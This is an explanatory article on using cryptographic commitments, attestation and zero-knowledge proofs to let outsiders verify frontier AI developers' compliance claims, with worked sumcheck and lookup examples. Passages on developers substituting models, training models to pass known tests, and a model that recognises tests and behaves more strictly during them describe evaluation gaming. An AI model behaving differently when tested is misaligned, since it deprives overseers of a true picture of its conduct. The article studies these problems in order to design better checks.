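# Cryptographic proof of compliance by AI developers: incentives, confidentiality and the making of a norm

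## What does it mean to prove compliance cryptographically?

Cryptographic proof of compliance is a group of methods that let an AI developer show outsiders that it has kept a rule or a promise without revealing the secret material behind the claim. The methods come from cryptography, which began with secret messages and now also covers ways for people who distrust one another to sign data, check it and detect later changes to it. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish many compliance claims, statements that they have met a legal duty or a commitment of their own. For example, a developer may state that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, or that the public is using the same model that passed the tests.

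Outsiders could check many of these claims easily if they had the model's weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour. But anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers usually keep them secret. Regulators, customers and rivals can then only send the model questions and read its answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) observes that outsiders in this position have to take a developer's published test results at face value. Iago Baumann, a law student writing for the LexTech Institute in 2025, made the same point about regulators, who must rely on the developer's word if they cannot inspect a model.

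A recurring worry in this literature is that a company can test one model and serve another. *NanoZK* (2026) calls this model substitution and includes cases such as serving a cheaper model, a more coarsely rounded copy of the same model, or stored answers. According to the paper, only contracts currently deter it. Someone other than the developer can also be responsible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes a post in which the developer Anthropic pointed to routing services that swap models to save money and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

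### The basic tools

Every method in this field involves a prover, who makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a verifier, who checks the evidence. A shopper who shows an identity card to buy wine is the prover, and the cashier is the verifier. The card also reveals the shopper's name and exact date of birth, which the cashier doesn't need to know.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. People usually make one with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. A forecaster who publishes the hash of her election prediction in June can reveal the prediction in December, and anyone can confirm that she did not alter it. If the prediction is a single name, a reader could hash every candidate's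 name and look for the match, so she adds a long random number to the file before hashing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the idea to international agreements. Under one of its sample rules, developers would give at least one independent governing body a commitment to every checkpoint, a saved state of a model in training, without revealing the checkpoint itself.

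A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A phone, for example, checks its maker's signature before it installs an update. The signature shows who issued the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the message is true.

An attestation is a report, signed by a chip, of which software is running inside a protected area of that chip. This area, called a trusted execution environment, shields data and code from the machine's own operator. *RFC 9334*, a reference document on attestation, gives the example of a healthcare system that might refuse to send patient records to a computer not known to be in a good state. The computer produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and the healthcare system uses the appraisal to decide whether to send the records.

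A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect any later alteration. If a university recorded every degree it awarded in such a log, it could not secretly add one to the entries from ten years ago, because anyone who had kept the log's summary hash from that time would find that the entries no longer matched it.

A zero-knowledge proof is evidence that a precise statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. The shopper could use one instead of the card. If the government has signed a digital record of her birth date, her phone can prove to the cashier that a signed record exists with a date more than 18 years ago, without revealing anything else about the record.

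### One model, tested and then served

Suppose a developer finishes training a model with weights W and computes their hash, a short value h = H(W). It signs the statement "version 1 of our model has commitment h" and enters it in a transparency log. Nobody, including the developer, can now pass off different weights as version 1. The log also prevents the developer from quietly signing one value for the evaluator and another for its customers. At this stage outsiders know only that the developer has committed to a particular file. They can't tell from the hash whether the file contains model weights.

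An outside evaluator then tests the model. If she only sends questions to the developer's interface, she can't tell whether the system answering them has weights that hash to h. South and colleagues address this by having the developer return, for each test question x, an answer y and a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know weights W whose hash is h and which produce y from x." The proof has to cover the hash and the answer together, because otherwise the developer could hash one set of weights and answer with another. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) does this by computing the hash inside the proof and revealing the hash but not the weights. The developer can hand over all the proofs or combine them in a further proof that discloses only the final score.

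The evaluator signs a report that gives the score and h. Her signature shows that the report is hers, but not that she chose good questions or that the developer had not trained the model on them beforehand.

Months later, a member of the public sends the developer a question, and the developer returns an answer with a proof of the same form as before. The verifier, who may be the user, a regulator or a journalist, checks that the proof is valid and that the value h in it matches both the log and the evaluator's report. If both checks pass, the weights that produced this answer are the ones the evaluator tested. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, follows this pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a client downloads one commitment for the model, then one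 proof for each request.

Each proof covers a single answer and takes far more computing than the answer itself, so a developer is unlikely to supply one every time. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge answers at random. This could work because a developer that substitutes a cheaper model for one answer in twenty would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.95^60) of escaping 60 random challenges. The calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict which answers users will challenge, and that the cheaper model's answers differ from those of the committed model.

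A proof made after the developer sends an answer is also slightly weaker than one made before. South and colleagues concede that it shows that the developer has the committed model and that this model can produce y from x. It does not show that this model produced the original answer. A signature on that answer would help a little, since the developer could not later dispute what it had sent.

The settings around the model are a larger gap. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what customers currently cannot check, which includes the model's identity, the numerical precision, the hidden prompt (instructions that the developer places before the user's question) and the reasoning budget (a limit on how much the model works through before it answers). A developer can rewrite the hidden prompt and leave h unchanged. The proof covers the prompt only if the statement being proved does, for instance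 because the developer has also committed to the prompt. Song, an independent researcher, proposes a design meant to cover all the items on this list without disclosing them.

Zero-knowledge proof is one kind of inference verification, which means checking that an output came from a stated set of weights. (Inference is running a trained model to produce an output.) *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, compares it with two alternatives. With attestation, the chip reports that the server has loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. The verifier must then trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and their handling of keys, and current chips offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. With recomputation, someone runs the same input again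 on a trusted machine and compares the outputs. That machine needs the weights, and the outputs have to be repeatable, which is difficult because a graphics processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a different result. A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip, but the verifier relies on mathematical assumptions and on the correctness of the checking software. Some systems, including the one that South and colleagues use, also need a trusted setup, in which a group of contributors creates the system's public parameters from secret random values. The proofs are secure only if at least one contributor then destroyed their secret values. Other systems, such as *NanoZK*, need no trusted setup.

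### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) observed in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that a proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road map has a round trip visiting every town exactly once is to show the trip, but this also gives the verifier the route. The paper defines zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing except that the claim is correct.

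A standard protocol for the map shows how this is possible. The prover gives the towns random new names and makes a separate commitment for every pair of towns, recording whether a road joins them. The verifier then tosses a coin. On heads, the prover opens all the commitments and reveals the renaming, and the verifier checks that they match the original map. On tails, the prover opens only the commitments along the round trip, and the verifier checks that they form one loop of real roads through every town. A prover who knows no such trip can prepare for heads or for tails but not both, so they fail at least half the time. Their chance of passing 40 rounds, each with new random names, is about one in a trillion.

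Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds. More precisely, the verifier accepts every true statement with probability 1 when both sides follow the protocol (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). The guarantee applies only to the exact statement in the proof. FlashProve's statement concerns a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by a fixed rule, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic and often some randomness. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers compared 192 replies from conventional inference with the whole-number version, and none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A provider that honestly served the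 conventional version would therefore fail a strict check.

Soundness means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Katz's definition limits this probability to 2⁻ᵏ, where the parties choose k in advance, whatever strategy a cheating prover uses. Cryptographers call a system an "argument" instead of a "proof" when the limit holds only against provers with realistic computing power. South and colleagues use arguments for AI models. These systems also need more than ordinary soundness, because the prover must show that it knows suitable weights, not merely that such weights exist. Hashes are short and weight files are long, so many possible files share any given h, and one of them might produce the answer in question even though nobody could find it.

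Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The precise definition uses a hypothetical program, called a simulator, that is given the statement but not the secret. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, some efficient simulator can produce a record of the conversation that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. In the map protocol, the verifier sees either the known map under random names or a loop through randomly named towns, and could have drawn either one without the prover's help.

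A proof system can be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) proves answers from open-weight models, whose weights are already public, and its main proof is not zero-knowledge. *Sable* estimates that proofs of this type would leak a secret set of weights after about 20,000 uses. Even a zero-knowledge proof hides only what the statement being proved does not reveal. According to Infobae, FlashProve conceals a model's weights but not its architecture.

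Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every true statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that someone with the right secret could check quickly. "Weights with hash h produce this answer" is one of them, since anyone with the weights could run the model. Such proofs are therefore possible for AI models, and the obstacle is the amount of computation they require.

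### A correct computation and a safe system

These proofs establish the integrity of a computation, meaning that the stated weights and input give the stated output. Safety is a separate property that depends on what the outputs do in the world, so a valid proof can accompany instructions for making a weapon.

The link between the two has to come from the evaluation, and South and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on it. A developer could train a model to score well on a known set of tests and then serve that same model to users, and in their words it "would verify and pass all checks but be fundamentally bad".

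They also describe a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor reports safety results for a carefully adjusted model and then serves the unadjusted one because it performs better. The commitment h would expose this at the first challenge, because the two models have different weights. The real Volkswagen affair was harder to catch because the tested and sold cars ran the same software, which detected the conditions of an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly during it, so comparing the two cars would have revealed nothing.

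Language models can show something similar without anyone having designed it. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, which relays a report in the Guardian, describes the safety analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model showed awareness of being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated system. The report adds that a model which recognises a test may follow its ethical guidelines more strictly, so testers may underestimate the harm it could do. In such a case, the evaluation is a poor guide to how the model will behave with users, even though the tested and served weights are identical and every proof is valid.

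### What an ordinary audit offers

The established alternative is to let an independent auditor inspect the model under a promise of confidentiality and certify the result. *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, describes the weaknesses of this arrangement. The company under audit pays the auditor. Models change continually, and audits are expensive. Companies may not want to reveal a model even to an auditor, and the public cannot repeat the check.

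In their comparison with finance, a financial auditor certifies a balance sheet, which is the final product and is the same for every reader. An AI auditor certifies a model, but the public receives separate answers, and the certificate does not show that any of them came from that model. The auditor can check that link by keeping a copy of the model and rerunning answers on request, but this is slow and requires the developer to share its weights.

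Unlike a proof, an auditor can ask whether the tests addressed the right dangers, read internal documents, interview staff and notice a problem that nobody had thought to state precisely. The quality of her audit depends on her access, and FAR.AI notes that outside evaluators of frontier models often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build them.

The auditor judges the model with commitment h, and the proofs show that the answers people receive come from that model, so her judgement applies to those answers too. A court or regulator might still not accept the proofs. Baumann argues that they must first be admissible as evidence, and that technologists, lawyers, standards bodies and governments would have to develop standards for what counts as a valid proof.

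## Which safety and legal commitments can a proof check?

A proof can only establish an exact statement, so someone first has to restate the duty or promise as one. This is straightforward for a score on a fixed test, harder for a duty that depends on facts only the developer knows, and probably impossible for one that depends on a word like "adequate".

Frontier developers' duties come from laws, voluntary codes and their own policies. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The company must also publish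 a transparency report with each new model, and it may not make materially false statements about these risks or about how it follows its framework. The *National Law Review* lists the framework and the report among the obligations already in effect.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, although the code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting say in an accompanying statement that they expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its obligations. The code also requires signatories to have a safety framework, so a developer's own policy has become part of what regulators look at.

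### Duties that a proof could check now

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report. Suppose a report states that a model answered 12 of 500 questions correctly on a test of weapons knowledge. Stated exactly, the claim is "the model with commitment h gives the right answer to 12 of the 500 questions in the file with hash t", and the method of South and colleagues could prove it without revealing the weights. The marking must also be exact. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark by a fixed rule, but if a second AI model grades written answers, the statement must also cover that model and its instructions.

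Model identity is just as exact, though it doesn't quite match what the law asks. A new report is due when a developer deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A commitment reveals that the weights have changed, but not whether the change was substantial. SB 53 leaves the developer to describe in its framework how it decides this, and a developer that wanted a provable rule would have to choose a measurable one, such as the amount of further training. (Claims about training raise separate problems, which come up again with agreements between rival developers.)

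Many developers also promise to keep certain safeguards switched on. If a framework states that a particular filter screens every request, the developer could commit cryptographically to that filter and attach to each answer a proof that the filter ran on the request and allowed it. A user who received an answer without a proof would know something was wrong. The proof would not show that the filter works well, so a filter that approved every request would still pass.

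Redaction is a less obvious candidate for proof. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main duties, allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but requires them to keep the complete text for five years. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the complete text alongside the redacted version. A regulator who later asked for the original could then confirm that nobody had changed it. A zero-knowledge proof could also show the public, on the day of publication, that the two versions are identical outside the redacted passages. The regulator would still have to judge whether the redactions were necessary.

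Deadlines are exact too, but they seldom need advanced cryptography. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, access to a new framework "within five business days" of confirming it. The office knows when the document arrived, so only the date of confirmation could be disputed. A signed entry in a transparency log would settle that.

### Duties that depend on trusted inputs

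Some duties are defined exactly, but a proof of compliance has to assume that the records it uses are accurate and complete. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A developer could commit to its incident records and prove that every report met its deadline. The proof would be valid even if an employee had entered a false discovery date or the company had left a serious incident out of its records. A transparency log would expose deleted entries, but not incidents that were never recorded.

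Information from other people helps reveal missing records. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, and a regulator who received such a report could ask the developer to show the matching entry in its records. For filters, a regulator who sees only the developer's log cannot know whether it includes every request, but users who keep signed receipts for their requests can check whether theirs are in it. Neither check guarantees completeness, but both make omissions risky when the developer can't tell which events other people have noticed.

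Proving where data came from is similarly difficult. The EU code suggests reviewing training data for signs of tampering. A developer could commit to a dataset and a scanning program, then prove that the program found nothing suspicious. This would not prove that a document in the dataset came from a hospital or a newspaper. The hospital could sign the document, but the verifier would then be relying on the hospital and on how carefully it guards its signing key.

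Outside evaluation also mixes exact facts with facts that someone must vouch for. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's requirement for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". A signature can establish that a named organisation evaluated the model with commitment h. Another organisation might certify the evaluator's qualifications, but a verifier would have to trust the certifier's standards. Financial independence is difficult to establish from documents supplied by the developer and evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find any after "reasonable efforts".

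California's legislators anticipated part of this difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider "external verifiability" when it recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, so that people outside a company can check whether the law covers it. The current definitions use training computation and revenue. Financial auditors already certify revenue, but outsiders have no equally established way to confirm how much computation a training run used.

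### Duties that call for judgement

Under SB 53, developers must describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before deployment. Signatories to the EU code commit to "appropriate" measures, a "state-of-the-art" framework and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A faster proof system would not help with these duties, because there is no agreed procedure for determining whether a given model's safeguards are adequate. Two well-informed experts could study the same model and disagree because one expects more skilled attackers or tolerates less risk of disaster.

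A developer can replace the judgement that a filter is adequate with a number. For example, it could define an adequate filter as one that blocks at least 980 of 1,000 test requests, then prove to a verifier that its filter does so. People may still disagree about whether 980 is enough and whether the requests resemble real misuse, but outsiders can criticise a published threshold more easily than an unpublished judgement.

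There are reasons to keep some vague language. According to the EU code's recitals (its introductory statements of principle), the code's duties should be interpreted by their purpose because AI is developing quickly. A precise rule about today's filters may not cover next year's dangers, and companies may try to meet a numerical threshold without providing the protection it is meant to ensure. A regulator could set exact thresholds as a minimum and add a broader duty that human assessors enforce.

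The table takes one real duty of each kind. The formal statements are possible translations, and neither text contains them.

| Kind of duty | Wording | Formal statement | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now in principle | SB 53: the transparency report summarises "the results of those assessments" | The model with commitment h scores s on the test with hash t, under marking rule r | Whether the test measures the danger, and whether the developer knew the questions before it finished the model |
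| Checkable with trusted inputs | SB 53: report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" | For every entry in the incident log with commitment L, the report date is at most 15 days after the discovery date | Whether the log includes every incident, and whether the discovery dates are true |
| Not checkable because it needs judgement | EU code: determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | None. The nearest is "the model scores below threshold c on the test with hash t" | Whether c marks an acceptable level of risk |

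### How exact are developers' own promises?

Developers could write their frameworks in terms that a verifier can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) examined how far they do. It assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

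Two researchers assigned the initial scores, on a scale from 0 per cent (the framework never mentions the subject) to 100 per cent, and two others reviewed them for consistency. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. The median was 18 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since the older industries had decades to develop theirs.

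The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and one that makes detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

For cryptographic proof, the wording of the frameworks matters more than the ranking. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause has kept its word whether it pauses or not, so a regulator would learn nothing from a proof of compliance. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used terms like "severe" without defining them.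 Stelling and colleagues conclude that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify, and that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account.

Some commitments became less exact during the study. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the factor of two and the reference years. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025 and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though the companies might have had good reasons for them, for instance if the original figures were poorly chosen.

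The researchers' standard asks companies to pair a measurable sign of risk with a measurable level of protection that becomes compulsory when the risk reaches a set threshold. Promises in this form would suit a proof well. A developer might promise that if its model solves more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks, its filter will block at least 95 of 100 requests for help with such tasks. If the developer made cryptographic commitments to the model, the filter and both sets of tests, a verifier could check the whole promise without seeing any of them. The choice of 40 and 95 would still need a justification based on how an attack might unfold.

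The wording also has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Exact promises would make it easier for a developer to show compliance and for a regulator to show a violation.

### From a valid proof to a compliance decision

Even when a duty is exact, an auditor still has work to do after the proof passes. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a system that separates checking the proof from the auditor's later work. The name combines "zero-knowledge" with "MLOps" (machine learning operations), the routine work of building, releasing and monitoring models.

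An audit in ZKMLOps starts with a short document in which a software architect and an engineer record the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the proof system they have chosen and the weaknesses they accept by choosing it. The software then runs the setup, exchanges the keys the verifier needs, generates the proof and verifies it. Before each step, it checks that the necessary files exist. An organisation can switch proof systems without rebuilding the rest.

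In the worked example, an imaginary financial institution uses a secret model to calculate credit risk scores. An auditing company wants to know that the scores come from the approved model and approved input data. The institution commits to a bundle of files that includes the weights and the exact computation to be proved. If the bundle later changes, it no longer matches earlier proofs. The approved inputs go into a Merkle tree, which summarises the whole list in one hash and lets the institution prove that an input is on the list without revealing the others. The final proof shows that the committed model produced the score from an input on the approved list.

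If the proof is valid, the software returns "compliant", but Scaramuzza and colleagues treat the proof as only one factor in the auditor's decision. Before issuing a certificate, she must establish where the approved inputs came from and whether the statement in the proof matches what the regulator requires. She also needs evidence that the institution uses the committed model in its daily business. The researchers suggest that this could come from attestation of the running service, signed logs of which model the servers load, or a linked record of every answer.

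On an Apple M4 Pro computer, the system took 0.74 seconds to generate a proof and 0.15 seconds to verify it for a network with about 7,800 parameters, trained on a public set of German credit data. Running the network without a proof took under seven millionths of a second, so generating the proof took roughly 100,000 times as long. The software that coordinates the steps added about half a second, which was nearly a third of the total for this network but would matter little for a larger one.

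The researchers also tried five versions of an image-recognition network, with between about 415,000 and 3.5 million parameters. Each took about 7.8 seconds to prove, because the proving tool had padded all five computations to the same size. They ran each version only once. These results are encouraging for a bank with a small credit model, but frontier models are far larger. The experiments also covered only the model's answers, not other things an audit might examine, such as fairness or training.

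Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend a full zero-knowledge proof when an auditor asks about a particular answer and may want to check the evidence again months later. For a continuous stream of answers, they consider random sampling or protected hardware more practical. Their chosen proof system would be vulnerable to a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, but they accept this risk for the credit example because they expect the evidence to matter for only five to ten years.

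### Why the model must come before the test

A formal statement can also be true but misleading because of the order of events. A proof of a model's test score is valid even if the developer trained the model on the questions, because the proof covers only the model and the test, not which came first.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine recent schemes that use cryptography to certify properties such as accuracy or fairness while keeping the model secret. It found that the guarantees of six were at least partly limited, either because they covered only the data used in the audit or because the schemes seemed to assume a public test set. The paper emphasises that the cryptography in these schemes is not broken. The schemes prove what they state, but a customer who reads "certified accurate" would reasonably expect the model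 to be accurate on her own questions too.

The order matters for statistical reasons. Suppose the developer fixes the model, and an evaluator then draws n questions at random from the kind she cares about. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the model's test score differs from its true accuracy on such questions by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 questions, the chance of an error above five percentage points is at most about 1.3 per cent. This bound no longer holds if the developer adjusts the model after seeing the questions, because the model then depends on which questions were drawn. It also fails if the developer retakes the same test until it passes.

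Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues had already proposed a protocol with the safer order in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. It lets a model provider show a customer that its model reaches an agreed accuracy. The provider first commits to the model, and the customer commits to a set of test questions with their correct answers. The customer reveals the test only after both sides have deposited collateral. The provider then runs the committed model on the test and returns the outputs with proofs, from which the customer can calculate the accuracy.

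The two commitments assure the customer that the provider did not adapt the model to the test, and assure the provider that the customer did not swap in harder questions after seeing how the model performed. No proof can stop either side from walking away, so both put up collateral. Without it, a provider could quit on seeing questions that its model would fail, and a customer could demand expensive proofs with no intention of paying. In a regulated industry, a fine for refusing to finish the test might serve the same purpose.

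Luck and colleagues list an accuracy scheme by Kang and co-authors among the three that withstand the problem. Luck and colleagues' own template applies the same principle to any property an auditor can test, requiring test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. This practically rules out certification on a public benchmark, and an evaluator who reveals her questions during one audit needs new ones for the next. For tests of dangerous knowledge, this could be expensive because experts have to write the questions.

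A developer reporting a score under SB 53 could therefore enter the model's commitment in a transparency log before the evaluator releases the test, and anyone could later confirm the order from the log. Nobody could tell from the log whether someone had already leaked the questions, so the verifier still has to trust the evaluator's security. Even the duty to report a test score, the most exact in the table, depends partly on a trusted input.

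## How does a zero-knowledge proof of a model's answer work, and what does it cost?

A zero-knowledge proof turns a run of the model into a very large set of equations between whole numbers. The verifier tests these equations together at points the prover cannot predict. If even one equation is false, the test almost certainly fails. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a graphics processor.

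### From a model to a set of equations

The developer first commits to the weights. It will later have to prove claims about the numbers inside the commitment, so a single hash of the file is not enough. FlashProve and *Sable* both use an error-correcting code, which stretches the list of weights into a longer list. Two different sets of weights give coded lists that differ in a large share of places (more than half, in *Sable*'s case). The developer puts the coded list into a Merkle tree. A false claim about the weights conflicts with the list in so many places that a verifier who checks a modest number of them at random will almost certainly find a conflict. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to make this commitment, and each client downloads 6.5 MB of it. The commitment hides the weights for about 16 million requests, after which the developer must make a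 new one.

Next, the developer restates the model in whole numbers. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. On a graphics processor, the order depends on how many requests it is handling, and one different token can change every token after it. A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result for each input, so *Sable* stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 with a shared scale, and fixes a rounding rule for every step.

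The proof's arithmetic also wraps around at a prime number p, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. In *Sable*, p is about 2.1 billion. Small primes make proofs fast but can allow fraud. If an intermediate value could exceed p, a dishonest prover could swap it for a different number with the same remainder when divided by p. *Sable* prevents this by proving limits on the intermediate values. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 530 million, which is below p.

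The prover then runs the restated model and records the intermediate values in what cryptographers call a trace. The prover already has the reply, so it can feed in the prompt and the reply together and check that each token follows from the ones before it, which is faster than generating the reply again. For a text of 16,384 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, *Sable* counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace. These do not fit in memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values when it needs them again.

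### Proving the matrix products

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Checking such a product takes much less computation than producing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can choose a list r of 1,000 random numbers and compare (rA)B with rC, which takes about three million multiplications. If C contains an error, the two results will very probably differ. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, to check answers from open-weight models. The method doesn't suit a secret model, because the verifier needs both A and B, and one of them contains the weights.

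The sumcheck protocol removes this need by letting a prover convince a verifier of the total of a very long list of terms that the verifier can't see.

Suppose a small part of a model multiplies the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2 by the inputs 2, 5, 3 and 6 and adds the results. The prover claims that the total is 35. We can label the four positions (a, b) = (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The formula W(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b gives the four weights at these positions, and X(a, b) = 2 + a + 3b gives the four inputs. (Most lists of four numbers would also need a term in ab.) The formulas also have values at other points, such as a = 3 and b = 2, and these values have no meaning in the model but are useful for testing the claim.

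In the first round, the prover adds the products W × X over both values of b, leaves a open, and sends the resulting formula:

g(a) = 11 + 11a + 2a²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11 + 24 = 35. She then picks a random value for a, say 3, and works out that g(3) = 62. In the second round, the prover fixes a = 3 and sends the product as a formula in b:

h(b) = 30 + 8b − 6b²

The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 30 + 32 = 62, picks b = 2 at random and calculates that h(2) = 22. This reduces the claim about the whole list to a claim about one point, that W(3, 2) × X(3, 2) = 22. The two values are 2 and 11, so the claim is true.

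A prover who falsely claimed a total of 36 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 11 + 12a + 2a², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. At a = 3 this formula gives 65 instead of 62, so the prover must then defend another false total. The formula 30 + 11b − 6b² would pass the second check, but at b = 2 it gives 28 instead of the true product, 22. The fraud succeeds only if one of the verifier's random choices is a point where the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different quadratic formulas agree at two points at most, and *Sable* draws each choice from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

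Sumcheck is unnecessary for adding four products, but it is useful for long lists because the number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the list. A list of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. To apply sumcheck to a whole matrix product, the verifier first picks a random combination of the entries of C, much as in Freivalds' algorithm, which reduces the claim about the matrix to a claim about a single total.

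### Proving everything else with lookup tables

Between the matrix products, a model computes functions that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, such as the exponential, which helps determine the weight of earlier tokens when the model processes each token. The developer can compute the correctly rounded result for every allowed input in advance and fix these results in a table. The prover then only has to show that each input-output pair in the trace is a row of the table.

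Tables also help with rounding. To show that 7,342 divided by 1,000 and rounded down is 7, the prover supplies the remainder, 342. An equation confirms that 7 × 1,000 + 342 = 7,342, and a lookup confirms that the remainder is between 0 and 999. Without the lookup, the prover could claim a result of 6 with a remainder of 1,342.

A single equation can check a whole batch of lookups. Suppose a table contains the values 1, 4 and 9, and the trace uses 4, 9 and 4. The prover commits to the number of times that each table value appears, which is 0, 2 and 1. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

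1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) + 1/(Z − 4) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9)

At Z = 10, both sides equal 4/3. If the trace contained a 5, the left side would include 1/(Z − 5), and the right side could match it at only a few values of Z. The prover must commit to the counts before learning Z, because otherwise it could choose counts that make the two sides agree at that point.

This check can miss a false value that appears exactly p times. The value's terms then add up to p/(Z − 5), which equals zero because p wraps around to zero in this arithmetic, so the value disappears from the equation. A long text needs hundreds of billions of lookups, far more than p, so *Sable* splits them into groups of at most about a billion and checks each group separately. Its prover spends almost all its time on lookups, commitments and the equations for individual steps. The matrix products, which make up most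 of the computation in ordinary inference, are comparatively quick to prove.

### Checking the result without the weights

Each sumcheck over the weights ends with a claim about their value at one random point, such as W(3, 2) = 2. This value combines all four weights (2 × 3 − 4 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 2). The prover shows that the committed weights give this value, and the verifier confirms it by opening random places in the coded list. The combined values and the opened places reveal a little about the weights, so a system for secret models must also disguise both with random numbers.

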